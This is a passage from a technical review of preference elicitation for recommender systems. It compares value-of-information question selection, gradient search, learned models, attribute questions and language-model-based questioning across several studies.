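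For plain attributes, Vendrov and colleagues point to richer models that are linear in their parameters but not in the attributes. For instance, the system could give each film a third number, comedy multiplied by drama. C becomes (0.6, 0.6, 0.36), and a user with the vector (1, 1, −2) values A and B at 1 and C at 0.48. The gradient search would then have to vary only comedy and drama and calculate the third number from them, since varying all three independently would produce impossible films.

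Linear utility is consistent with the model that produced the learned embeddings, but that model may still predict tastes poorly. In the paper's separate experiment on attribute questions, a linear model based on 100 film tags distinguished a film the user had liked from a randomly chosen one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for ranking films by popularity. The linear model had learned something about individual taste, but a simulation that treats its utilities as the truth does not account for its errors.

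### One recommendation, one question at a time

EVOI counts only the utility of the item the system recommends at the end. Users of film and music services usually want many recommendations over time. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) gives the example of a user whose utility is the sum of their affinities for everything they consume. For such a user, a question that improves the whole list could be worth more than one that improves only the top item.

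Users may also want to take an item while the system is still asking questions. Biyik and colleagues therefore scored each question by a weighted sum of its information value and the expected utility of the items it showed. They settled on equal weights, with which users saw better items during the questioning. Vendrov and colleagues measured only regret and EVOI, and listed standard ranking measures and studies with real users as future work.

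The paper's results show the drawback of choosing questions myopically. Exhaustive search always finds the question with the highest EVOI, but it had the lowest regret only for the first few questions on artificial items and the first two on films, where it then fell behind RandUserTopItem. Vendrov and colleagues take this as a sign that the system should plan several questions ahead. The result also limits how much a better search for high-EVOI questions can help, because even exhaustive search did no better over the whole conversation than a heuristic that ignores EVOI.

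In *Whom to Query for What*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study surveys in which the system chooses both the questions and the people to ask. They prove that making these choices greedily by information gain is close to optimal under standard assumptions. EVOI has no such general guarantee, as Boutilier's 2002 example shows.

Planning ahead takes a lot of computation, however, and most researchers still avoid it. Biyik and colleagues call it generally intractable. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which applies the same kind of calculation to AI assistants that ask clarifying questions, uses a one-step estimate and leaves multi-step versions to future work.

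### Learning answers and utilities from past conversations

Martin, Boutilier and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, try to remove several of these assumptions. They argue that linear utilities and Gaussian beliefs may be too restrictive for users, especially those with several interests, whom an average utility vector can describe badly. Updating the belief also requires slow approximations. The criticism of linear utility applies to the 2020 paper, but its method doesn't require Gaussian beliefs, since it can use any belief it can sample from.

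Their system has no utility vectors when it chooses questions. It works from the history h, the list of questions and answers so far. One neural network predicts the probability of each answer to a possible next question q. Another predicts EU(h), the utility the user would get from the item that the recommender would choose after that history. The value of a question is then

PEU(q | h) = Σᵣ P(r | h, q) EU(h + (q, r))

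where h + (q, r) is the history with the new question and answer added. This is the same criterion as before, but the networks learn both quantities from records of past conversations and of how satisfied users were with the final recommendation. If real users gave inconsistent answers or had non-linear tastes, the networks could in principle learn this from the records.

Martin and colleagues compared five network designs, and DeepSets performed best. It encodes each question-and-answer pair separately, adds up the results and makes its prediction from the total, so the order of the questions has no effect.

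They also used two methods to look several questions ahead. Depth-limited search examines every sequence of questions and answers up to a fixed length. With yes-or-no answers, looking two questions ahead means examining about 1,300 sequences if there are 18 possible questions, and 40,000 if there are 100. Monte Carlo tree search instead devotes a fixed amount of computation to the sequences that look most promising.

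The tests used two MovieLens datasets and Amazon reviews of CDs and vinyl records. The system asked up to ten yes-or-no questions per conversation about genres or tags, such as whether the user likes science fiction. The simulated user had a 10 per cent chance of giving up at each question, so about a third would complete all ten. This is more realistic than the 2020 tests, where users never leave.

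Across 3,000 conversations per method, the networks led to recommendations as good as or better than those from a Bayesian system that drew samples from a Gaussian belief. When both used the same search, the networks were usually faster and led to better recommendations. A prediction takes one pass through a network, while the Bayesian system must draw new samples to evaluate each possible answer.

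The results for planning were less encouraging. Depth-limited search gave better recommendations than tree search, but on the two datasets with 100 possible questions, it was computationally feasible only one question ahead. So on those datasets, a complete search one question ahead did better than a partial search that looked further. Tree search was useful mainly when computing time was limited.

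These tests don't show that dropping the linear assumption helps, because Martin and colleagues also simulated their users and gave them linear utilities, computed as dot products. The users' answers followed a logistic model, and the recommender that chose the final item still used a Gaussian belief and linear utility. The networks' advantage must therefore have come from something else, perhaps from avoiding the errors of approximate belief updates.

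The networks also don't replace the gradient search. The system chose from at most 100 questions, so it could score every one, which is impractical for pairs drawn from a million items. The networks need records of past conversations that cover a wide range of questions. Martin and colleagues generated theirs by asking questions at random, and acknowledge that records from a system already in use would have covered fewer of the possible questions.

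## Asking about attributes, and asking in ordinary language

People often can't compare whole items because they don't know either one or, as with cars, have dozens of features to weigh. Vendrov and colleagues therefore adapt their method to partial comparisons, such as "a truck or a coupe?" or "a comedy or a drama?", which mention only a few attributes.

### The "all else equal" reading

A partial comparison gives values for a small set S of attributes and leaves the rest open. To learn from the answer, the system has to assume something about the rest. Vendrov and colleagues assume that users answer as if every attribute outside S had the same value in all the options, and that those shared values don't affect the answer. They acknowledge that the best interpretation may depend on the domain.

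Linear utility satisfies this assumption. The attributes outside S add the same amount to the utility of every option, so they cancel out of the logistic response model:

R(xᵢ | q; u) = exp(xᵢ,ₛ · uₛ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ,ₛ · uₛ / τ)

where the subscript s means that only the attributes in S count. Suppose a user gives comedy a weight of 1, drama 0.6 and subtitles −0.3. If neither film has subtitles, comedy wins by 1 to 0.6. If both have them, it wins by 0.7 to 0.3. The difference is 0.4 either way, so the system can ask "comedy or drama?" without mentioning subtitles.

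The assumption fails when attributes interact. Suppose instead that subtitles bother this user only in comedies, where they give away the jokes and lower a film's utility by 0.8. Without subtitles, the user still prefers comedy, by 1 to 0.6, but with subtitles the user prefers drama, by 0.6 to 0.2. "Comedy or drama?" then has no single correct answer, and either reply will mislead the system about part of the catalogue.

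People may also fail to hold everything else equal. A user choosing between action and romance may picture a typical film of each kind, and typical action films are more violent. The answer "romance" could then reflect a dislike of violence, even if the user's utility is linear.

### ContPartial

Vendrov and colleagues call their search for partial comparisons ContPartial. In the final question, each option either has an attribute (1) or does not (0), but during the search the values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Like ContDeepRetr, ContPartial recommends only real items, which it looks up again at every gradient step. It maximizes

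EVOI(x₁, …, xₖ) − λ Σᵢ ‖sort(xᵢ) − j‖₁

Here sort(xᵢ) lists an option's values in ascending order, and j is a list of zeros followed by p ones, where p is the number of attributes each option should mention. The penalty therefore adds up how far the p largest values are from 1 and how far the others are from 0. With p = 1, an option with 0.8 for comedy, 0.3 for drama and 0.1 for violence has a penalty of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. When the search ends, the system rounds the p largest values to 1 and the others to 0, which turns this option into "comedy".

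Rounding can reduce a question's EVOI by any amount. The 2010 theorem doesn't limit this loss, because the recommendations are whole films and the question must consist of a few attributes. ContPartial relies on the penalty instead. Its weight λ starts at 0.01 and grows by 10 per cent at each of 100 steps, staying below 1 for about half the search and ending above 100. The search can therefore explore mixtures of attributes at first but must settle on p of them by the end.

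Vendrov and colleagues tested ContPartial on 10,307 films, using the 100 most common tags from the Tag Genome, a dataset that scores how well each tag fits each film. They represented the belief with 100,000 user embeddings and restarted the search 100 times. They compared ContPartial with random questions, exhaustive search and a greedy method, which starts with the tag whose utility varies most between users and keeps adding whichever tag gives the highest EVOI. The test measured only the EVOI of the first question, so it doesn't show how quickly these questions would reduce regret.

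With one tag per option and few options, ContPartial beat the greedy method, and its questions were nearly as good as the best possible one. With more options and several tags per option, the greedy method did better.

This result is weaker than it may seem. With 100 tags, there are only 4,950 questions comparing one tag with another, fewer than the 10,000 gradient steps in 100 restarts. A system could score them all, as Martin and colleagues later did with yes-or-no questions about attributes. Gradient search is more useful with four single-tag options, which allow 3.9 million questions. But the number of questions also grows quickly with the number of tags per option, reaching about 12 million for two options with two tags each, and the greedy method did better on the larger problems with several tags.

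### Words that mean different things to different people

One tag in the paper's sample conversation is "predictable". Vendrov and colleagues note that the tag is highly informative, but that people who like such films probably wouldn't describe their taste that way. A fan might call the same films comforting. If the system offers "predictable" as an option, this user may reject it, and the system will then recommend fewer of the films they enjoy. The response model doesn't allow for this error because it assumes that the user and the system mean the same thing by a tag.

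Göpfert, Chow and colleagues, including Vendrov, Lu and Boutilier, took up this problem in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (2022). An attribute is soft if no authoritative source can settle which films have it, as with "funny" or "thought-provoking". A film's director is a hard attribute.

Their method represents a soft attribute as a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in the space of item embeddings. To find the direction for "funny", the system trains a logistic classifier to distinguish films that users tagged as funny from films the same users tagged only with other words. The classifier's weights form the CAV, and the dot product of the CAV with a film's embedding measures how funny the film is. CAVs can also show where users understand a word differently.

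Biyik and colleagues used CAVs to choose questions by EVOI. Their system can show the user some films and ask whether they would prefer something funnier or less funny. It assumes the user answers by comparing these films with an imaginary ideal film, whose embedding points in the same direction as the user's utility vector. On MovieLens, the CAVs for the 164 most common tags scored a film with the tag higher than one without it 73 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

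In the paper's simulations, users revealed the most about their preferences when they picked a film and then commented on one of its attributes. Picking a film without commenting came second, and answering only attribute questions came third. The attribute questions did about as well as the others at first, but the simulation had only five attributes, so further questions soon added little. Choosing questions by EVOI also led to better recommendations than using either of two criteria based on information.

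Biyik and colleagues also modelled uncertainty about each CAV, which improved the ranking of items by 10 to 15 per cent over treating every CAV as exact. However, they assumed that each attribute has one true meaning for everyone and explicitly set personal meanings aside. Their system can therefore learn to put less weight on answers about "predictable", but it can't learn that a particular user means something else by the word.

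### Artist questions on YouTube Music

Boutilier and other Google researchers have used attribute questions with real users on YouTube Music. As Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) describe in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, new users scroll through a list of artists, select the ones they like and stop whenever they want. The system chooses which artists to show next based on the user's selections and skips. It asks about artists because questions about individual tracks would cover too little of the catalogue in a short session. Artists and tracks share the same embedding space, so an answer about an artist also provides information about tracks.

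The published rule gives each artist q the score

Score(q) = pCTR(q) + λ Coverage(q)

The first term is the predicted click-through rate, the probability that the user will select the artist. The second measures how much the artist adds to the range of music the questions have covered, and λ sets its weight.

Neither term in the score estimates how much an answer would improve the recommendations, so the score is not EVOI. An artist whom almost everyone selects has a high predicted click-through rate, but selecting that artist is weak evidence of a user's taste. In *Preference Elicitation for Music Recommendations*, Meshi, Feldman and colleagues (2023) call the selection methods heuristic. Hsu and colleagues mention that the deployed methods use "information gain/value" to select artists, but they don't explain how this relates to the published score.

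In a live experiment, a new model for predicting clicks raised the click-through rate by 2.06 per cent over the previous model, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.20 to 3.92 per cent. YouTube Music then adopted the new model. The experiment didn't test the coverage term. When Hsu and colleagues raised the coverage weight from 0.1 to 0.2, selections rose by 0.79 per cent, with a margin of error of 1.98 points. When they lowered it to 0.05, selections rose by 0.75 per cent, with a margin of 1.22 points. Either change may have had no effect.

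These experiments measured how many artists people selected, not whether the system then recommended better music. The usage data suggest the selections were informative, because users were more likely to select artists similar to those they later listened to most. This link could be partly circular, since the selections also influenced what the system recommended. Hsu and colleagues expect that influence to weaken over a longer period as users search and explore for themselves.

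### Language models

A language model can phrase a question naturally and interpret a free-form answer, but the system still needs a way to decide what to ask. Ryu and colleagues choose questions by EVOI and use a language model only for the wording. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write the next question directly. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) and *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) choose questions by information gain.

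| Work | What represents the user | Where questions come from | How the system chooses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryu and colleagues | An embedding of 128 numbers | Sets of films, or a film and one of 33 attributes | Gradient search for high EVOI |
| Montazeralghaem and colleagues | A written profile | A fine-tuned language model | The model writes one question, without scoring alternatives |
| Choudhury and colleagues | A set of written hypotheses | A language model | Highest information gain about the hypotheses |
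| Xu and colleagues | A list of 32 numbers | A fixed survey | Highest information gain about other answers |

Only Ryu and colleagues use the 2020 gradient search, and they change its objective. They maximize

F(q) = (L/m) Σᵣ ‖Σⱼ uⱼ R(r | q; uⱼ)‖

where L is the length of the longest item embedding, m is the number of sampled users, and the double bars give the length of a vector. If items could have any embedding of length L, the best recommendation after an answer would point in the same direction as the average utility vector of users who give that answer. The formula already includes the value of this ideal recommendation, so the search only has to adjust the question. As in ContFree, a question can score well because of a recommendation that no real film could match.

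Ryu and colleagues used this system to generate 100,000 film conversations with simulated users. Templates turned each exchange into stock sentences, and Google's Gemini Ultra then reworded them. Human raters compared 600 of the reworded conversations with their stock versions and preferred the reworded version 84 per cent of the time.

Rewording can also change the question. In one published example, the template question was whether the user wanted something "denser" than the film *White Squall*, but the reworded question was whether they would be interested in something similar. The system had calculated the EVOI of the template question, so that value no longer applied to the question used in the conversation.

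To test whether the conversations were informative, Ryu and colleagues had a language model guess which of two films a user would prefer, one from the top quarter of the user's ranking and one from the bottom quarter. The model was right 51.5 per cent of the time when it had only a written profile of the user, and 61.3 per cent when it also had seven turns of conversation.

This improvement is not clear evidence for EVOI. Two language models told to use the same types of question in their conversations reached 59.7 per cent accuracy, and the margin of error was more than two points. The comparison was also uneven. In the EVOI conversations, the simulated user's answers came from the embedding that determined the correct choice. In the others, the model playing the user had only the written profile, which the recommender already had.

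Montazeralghaem and colleagues create their training data by working backwards from a complete profile. A language model orders the facts in the profile from general to specific and writes questions that would reveal them. The system then removes the facts one question at a time, starting with the most specific. Each resulting incomplete profile is paired with the question that would reveal the next missing facts. The researchers fine-tune Gemma, a small language model, to write that question when given the incomplete profile. The trained model tends to begin with broad topics such as genre and move on to details such as directors or special effects.

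In the test, another language model used a hidden profile to answer up to ten questions. Fine-tuning the questioner raised ROUGE, a measure of word overlap between the recovered profile and the hidden one, from 0.40 to 0.68. BLEU, a similar measure, rose from 0.28 to 0.49. These scores count any fact recovered from the profile, including facts that would not change a recommendation. The test included no recommendations, so it can't show whether these questions are better than ones chosen by EVOI.

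Choudhury and colleagues' system keeps an explicit set of hypotheses, such as the people a player might have in mind in a game of 20 Questions. A language model proposes hypotheses, and the system discards any that conflict with earlier answers and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then proposes several questions, and the system estimates the information gain of each. A question scores well if its answer is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the system knew which hypothesis was true. "Is this person European?" can meet both conditions, but "Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal?" fails the second, because even someone who knew the person's name might not know the answer.

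In Choudhury and colleagues' tests of 20 Questions, this method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the language model to ask questions. They also report better film recommendations, including when a different model simulated the user.

Myopic EVOI would be a poor criterion for 20 Questions. With 100 equally likely people, a single guess has a 1 per cent chance of being right. A yes-or-no question raises that chance to 2 per cent on average, whether it splits the people 50–50 or 1–99. The two questions therefore have equal EVOI, although the even split is far more useful if more questions will follow. Information gain is higher for the even split. A film recommender only has to find a film the user will like, so the success of information gain in 20 Questions is limited evidence for using it to recommend films.

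Xu and colleagues choose questions from surveys about people's values. Their system keeps a probability distribution over the 32 numbers that represent a user, and uses them to adjust a language model's internal activations so that its answers better match the user's. It favours questions whose answers would help predict the user's answers to other questions. Like EVOI, this criterion gives no weight to details about the user that would not affect the system's output, but it doesn't measure how much a better prediction would be worth to the user. The system stops asking when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the first question's score.

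They tested the system on recorded answers from British and American participants in the World Values Survey. After asking 6 per cent of the questionnaire, the system achieved 94 per cent of the improvement in accuracy that it got from using all of a person's answers. Standard adaptive testing achieved at most 42 per cent. Because the survey had only 226 questions, the system could score every unasked question and did not need a gradient search.
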